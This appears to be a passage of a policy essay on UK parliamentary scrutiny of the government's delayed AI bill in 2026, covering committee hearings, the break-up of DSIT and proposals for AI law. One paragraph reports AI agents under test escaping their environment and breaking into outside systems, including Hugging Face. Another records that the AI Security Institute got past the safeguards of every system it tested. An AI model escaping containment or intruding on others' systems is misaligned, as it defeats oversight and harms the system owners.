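On 25 February 2026 Onwurah questioned Narayan again, this time as a guest of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members are MPs and peers. The previous science committee had asked in 2023 for a gap analysis, a systematic search for AI risks that no existing rules cover. Onwurah asked whether anyone had completed it and what they had found. The exchange appears in the Joint Committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), an uncorrected transcript that neither Narayan nor the members had yet been able to check.

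Narayan said he had not seen a single review of that kind. The government had instead looked for gaps one harm at a time, and he gave the example of chatbots not covered by the Online Safety Act. Ministers were now seeking a power in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring those chatbots under the Act. Onwurah said, "You found one gap and identified it", and asked whether every regulator had looked for gaps in its own field. Narayan could not answer for regulators outside his department and offered to write. Fourteen months earlier, Kyle had told her committee that every regulator was already assessing the effects of AI.

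The Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti found a more serious weakness in the government's position. Three regulators had told the human rights committee that none of them could forbid the use of a new AI product. Narayan agreed that much of the regulation works after release, through liability for harm. He said the AI Security Institute made up for this by examining models before release and helping companies reduce the risks. But the institute cannot stop a release either, so if it found a model dangerous and the company disagreed, nobody clearly had the power to block it. Kyle's bill might not have solved this, because he had never said what would happen to a model that failed its tests.

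Onwurah then said that the institute had reported in December 2025 that it had overcome the safeguards of every system it tested, and she asked whether there was a plan to put it on a statutory footing. Narayan answered that its access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally" and that he had seen no reason to change its design, though he would keep the question under review. Kyle had wanted the institute to be independent so that ministers could not interfere with it, and good access to models does not prevent such interference.

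With this reply, ministers had stopped arguing for either half of Kyle's bill. Narayan's account of how the debate had moved on may explain why. He had just returned from an AI summit in India where, he said, people discussed the harms they were experiencing now. He described the Bletchley summit of 2023 as a "very insular, elite conversation" about long-term risks and opportunities. Kyle's bill, designed for "the AI systems of tomorrow", had less appeal for a minister who preferred to start with current systems.

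### Whether the delay was meant to please Washington

Lord Rook, a member of the human rights committee, asked Narayan about rumours that Britain wanted a technology deal with the United States so badly that it was neglecting other countries. Narayan called the United States "a very key ally" and said he had recently met ministers from India, Australia, France and Norway. He was answering a question about diplomacy and didn't discuss whether American views had affected the AI bill.

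That suspicion went back to February 2025. Jackson reports that the Guardian's unnamed Labour sources said ministers had delayed the bill to please the Trump administration. In her March interview, Onwurah said only that her committee had asked Patrick Vallance, the science minister, whether the lack of a bill was a response to criticism of Europe's approach by the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, and by Elon Musk. Jackson presents her question as a warning, under a headline about a delay "to Appease Trump Camp", and does not report Vallance's answer. DSIT's reply to the Guardian, as Jackson quotes it, did not mention the United States.

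Some circumstantial evidence supports the claim. In the same month as the Guardian's report, Vance attacked "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris, and Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's pledge on AI. The government also removed "safety" from the institute's name, although Narayan later told Onwurah that this reflected the growing importance of AI to national security. Ministers also had to consider trade. At her December 2025 appearance, Kendall was defending a deal that would keep American tariffs off British medicines for three years.

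The dates do not fit the sources' account very well. The consultation that Kyle had promised "shortly" in July 2024 was already late when Donald Trump won the presidential election that November. Kyle renewed his promise of a bill the day after the vote, and explained it to Onwurah's committee a month later. The sources also spoke only of a delay until the summer of 2025. By then Kyle had the copyright dispute to settle, and his successors put growth and child safety first. American opinion probably contributed to the hesitation in early 2025, but the only evidence that it was the main cause is what a few unnamed people told one newspaper.

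### A bill for growth

By spring 2026 the government was asking AI companies which rules they would like relaxed. Kendall told a House of Lords committee on 3 March that growing the economy through science and technology was her "absolute first priority". Her most senior official, Emran Mian, described a consultation on the AI Growth Lab, a planned scheme that would let companies try out AI products with some regulations modified. In the Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), he says the department had asked companies where regulation "may be getting in the way of your growth". DSIT had still not opened the consultation on binding rules for frontier developers, first promised in July 2024.

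The King's Speech of 2026 began a new session of Parliament, but ministers still did not introduce the bill. Kendall returned to Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 July and faced 105 questions, according to the committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Kendall had written to the committee a week earlier about online safety and the Sovereign AI Fund, a scheme to invest public money in British AI companies, according to Beyond the Vote.

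Eight days later, peers asked the government about AI legislation. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that a "regulation for growth Bill" was on its way, to make sure that the regulatory environment "drives the growth we need". The minister also praised the AI Security Institute for helping the government understand what new models can do.

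## A new prime minister and a narrower committee, July to December 2026

Andy Burnham, also from the Labour Party, became prime minister within four days of that answer. Before the end of July his government announced it would abolish DSIT. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), three departments would share its work: the Cabinet Office (which coordinates policy across government), an enlarged business department, and the department responsible for culture, sport and digital policy.

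Responsibility for AI was split between departments. On 20 July Narayan became Minister for Artificial Intelligence, a post shared between the Cabinet Office and the business department, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) records. He would also attend Cabinet. This was a promotion from junior minister, but it is less clear that AI policy gained standing, since Kyle and Kendall had been full members of the Cabinet with their own department. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that by 22 July peers had asked an urgent question about the department's break-up, putting the new administration under pressure to explain its funding and strategy for AI and science.

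Onwurah's objections were practical. In early August she warned that the departments taking on DSIT's responsibilities "may lack capacity to give them the attention they need", according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026). Three days later, Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reported her saying that ministers had not confirmed press reports about which teams would go where. Any officials still working on the AI bill belonged to DSIT, so Onwurah, whose job was to scrutinise them, did not officially know where they would end up. The three departments' ministers wrote to her committee about the changes on 8 September.

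### A question about voluntary commitments

By then Onwurah had a new reason to ask about the bill. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

She wrote to Narayan about the incident on 4 September, in a House of Commons letter headed *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what it meant for Britain's approach to AI safety, whether companies had to report such incidents, and how confident the government was in the tests that developers run before release. Her last question on the subject was whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient in light of this incident" or whether ministers were considering "additional statutory requirements".

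That question is about the core of Labour's promise, but the incident doesn't fit well as an argument for the bill Kyle described. The agents escaped during a test, before any release, so a duty to hand models to government testers might have made no difference. Onwurah's question about reporting is more relevant, because a law could require a developer to tell the government promptly when a model breaks out of a test, whoever is running it. Kyle had never publicly listed such a duty among the bill's aims.

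The other half of the letter was about Matt Clifford, who had drawn up the AI Opportunities Action Plan for Kyle and had advised the prime minister on AI. He chaired ARIA, a public body that funds cutting-edge research, and intended to keep that job alongside his new one with Anthropic, which Onwurah called a global lobbying role. She saw "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment anyone had made before agreeing to it. She also asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from passing out of ARIA, and whether it would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by excluding Clifford from particular decisions. Anthropic is one of the few companies that the AI bill would bind, so the appointment also affected who would be advising and lobbying ministers about the bill.

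Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) set out the government's position in a letter to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee and had written to him separately. He told Byrne that the "overriding priority" was "the safety and security of the British people" and that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also said that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, though he had published an article in the Times.

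Kendall had put growth first six months earlier, so the government's emphasis had changed, but its commitment was the same. It was considering every intervention and had not chosen one. Narayan did not give Byrne a date or promise to consult.

### A committee without a department

House of Commons committees mostly follow government departments, so the end of DSIT also changed Onwurah's position. In September the Commons turned Byrne's committee into the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and made it the lead committee for the enlarged business department. Onwurah's committee became the Science and Technology Committee. Its official remit now covers only the Government Office for Science, the small office that supports the government's chief scientific adviser (Research Agenda, *Science committee to go back to its old remit*, 2026).

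The vote was due on 14 September. The next morning Onwurah's committee questioned six witnesses about DSIT's closure, including Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, and Laura Gilbert, who leads on AI at the Tony Blair Institute. The committee published the transcripts nine days later under its new name, the Science and Technology Committee.

The narrower remit restricts the committee less than it seems to. As Research Agenda points out, the committee had the same remit before DSIT existed, and MPs used it in October 2022 to open the inquiry into AI governance that produced the reports of 2023 and 2024. Onwurah's committee can still hold inquiries and publish reports, and she can still publish her letters to ministers.

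Onwurah has lost her regular claim on the ministers in charge. Kyle and Kendall came to her committee because it shadowed their department. Narayan can now reasonably treat Byrne's committee as the main place to answer for AI policy, and the convention that ministers attend is probably weakest for committees that don't shadow their department. Half of Narayan's post is in the Cabinet Office, though, which is outside Byrne's lead role. That leaves some room for a committee that looks across departments, but how much depends on whether Narayan accepts Onwurah's invitations.

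On 13 October Byrne's committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning the AI Security Institute and senior officials. The next day it announced a long-term inquiry (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The inquiry will stay open as individual pieces of work finish, so that MPs can return to questions ministers have not answered. It will also examine the protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

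Byrne said that officials had admitted at the hearing that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". This is his summary of their evidence, but it fits Narayan's letter and Breese (2026), *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, which described the government as struggling the week before to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

The change of committee may not hurt the AI bill. Byrne's committee scrutinises a large economic department, which gives it more leverage over the ministers most likely to worry about the cost of regulation. But Onwurah had followed the promise for two years and knew where ministers' earlier answers conflicted, which a new lead committee has to learn from the transcripts.

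### Two proposals from Alex Sobel

The most detailed call for an AI bill that autumn came from a third committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, chaired by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. On 14 September it published the result of an inquiry that had begun in July 2025 and held ten public evidence sessions. Onwurah had questioned Narayan for the inquiry as a guest in February, but she was not a member of the committee, so its recommendations are not hers.

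Its case starts from the fact that no regulator can stop a dangerous system before its release, a weakness Shami Chakrabarti had exposed at that session. Because the law mostly applies to AI once it is in use, responsibility falls on users rather than designers. The members also found that powerful developers were passing liability down to the organisations that buy their systems, and that these organisations often know less about the risks and can do less to prevent them.

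The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) sets out a bill with duties that increase with the risk. After a public consultation on the details, the bill would ban some uses, possibly including subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of biometric data. Other high-risk systems would need approval before use. Everyone in the supply chain, from the designer of a model to the organisation using it, would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights. People would have a right to know when AI was affecting decisions about them, and a new independent regulator would set codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules.

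This is much closer to Onwurah's concerns before 2024 than Kyle's bill was. It would help visa applicants and workers judged by algorithms, whom Kyle had deliberately left out. Requiring prior approval would also give somebody the power to refuse, which was missing from Kyle's plan.

Sobel said these protections "cannot wait", but a single bill containing a new regulator, a list of banned uses and changes to data protection law would take a long time to agree. Adding copyright to the narrow bill in 2025 had already given ministers a reason to postpone it. The committee's proposal makes sense as a plan for AI law as a whole, and a short bill on frontier testing could come first without obstructing it.

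Sobel also introduced a private member's bill on 8 September to ban the development and use of artificial superintelligence in Britain. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. The bill defines the banned systems as those that could damage national security by overriding or getting around human authorities. Since nobody can safely build such a system to test whether it meets that definition, the bill would also require the steps leading up to one to be monitored and restricted. Those who broke the ban could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

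In a letter of 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to work for an international agreement. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the government refused to back the bill and called it the wrong approach. Without government support, the bill has very little chance of becoming law. The request about the G20 was more successful.

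### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

On 30 November Burnham made his first appearance as prime minister before the Liaison Committee, with Onwurah, Byrne and Sobel among the fifteen chairs present. Three days earlier there had been a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. According to the committee's transcript, Burnham told the chairs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools, and that there was no evidence the attackers had taken personal data. He added that he would have "something significant to say about AI" later in the session.

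Byrne asked Burnham about companies that use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop", and published the exchange that evening in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham answered by reading from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before, and he made the letter public. The institute's leaders wrote that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They stressed how uncertain they were, but believed that capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them.

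Burnham wanted countries to agree on four principles he called guardrails, described in Self's *Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'* (2026). The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second is that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, a point Onwurah had raised with Narayan in September. The third is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The fourth is that companies should build AI as a force for good and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

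Burnham planned to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls the agreement he is seeking the Manchester Compact. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, so he will be present when ministers settle their differences over AI. In early September he had abolished the Cabinet committee on digital and technology, which left no committee with a specific brief for either science or technology. The new committee partly fills that gap.

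Byrne wrote that his committee's report on AI safety, published a fortnight earlier, contained many of Burnham's principles. That may be so, but the institute's letter and the approaching G20 presidency would also have pushed Burnham in that direction.

### Whether a British bill should wait

The measures Self reports from Burnham's appearance include a G20 compact but no British AI bill, so it is unclear whether a bill would have to wait for the compact.

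There is a good case for settling the compact first. Most of the companies that Labour promised to regulate are American, and a British law can reach them only through what they do or sell in Britain. This limit matters especially for AI that improves itself, because a laboratory abroad could create the danger Burnham described without offering anything to British customers. And if the G20 agreed on standards that differed from a new British law, Parliament would have to change the law soon after passing it.

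The timetable is the main problem. If the G20 agreed a compact towards the end of 2027, ministers would then have to consult on a bill, draft it and get it through Parliament before an election due by 2029. Donelan had told the committee in 2023 that legislation takes about a year. The institute's own letter also counts against waiting, because it warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

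Britain has also tried starting with an international agreement before, and Labour promised a law in 2024 because it thought the voluntary agreement made at Bletchley was not enough. A G20 compact would probably be voluntary too, since the G20 cannot make law for its members. Each country would still need somebody with the authority to enforce the compact's principle of independent checks.

Burnham's record on international commitments was also short. In late September, Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). Two months later, he was urging other countries to unite behind the same principle. He may have had good reasons to prefer the G20, which includes the United States and China, but Britain would be more persuasive in asking others to accept independent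 checks if its own institute had the power to carry them out.

A worldwide limit on self-improving AI needs other countries to agree first, but while Burnham negotiates, Parliament could require companies operating in Britain to submit models for testing and report serious incidents. It could amend that requirement if the G20 agrees on something better.
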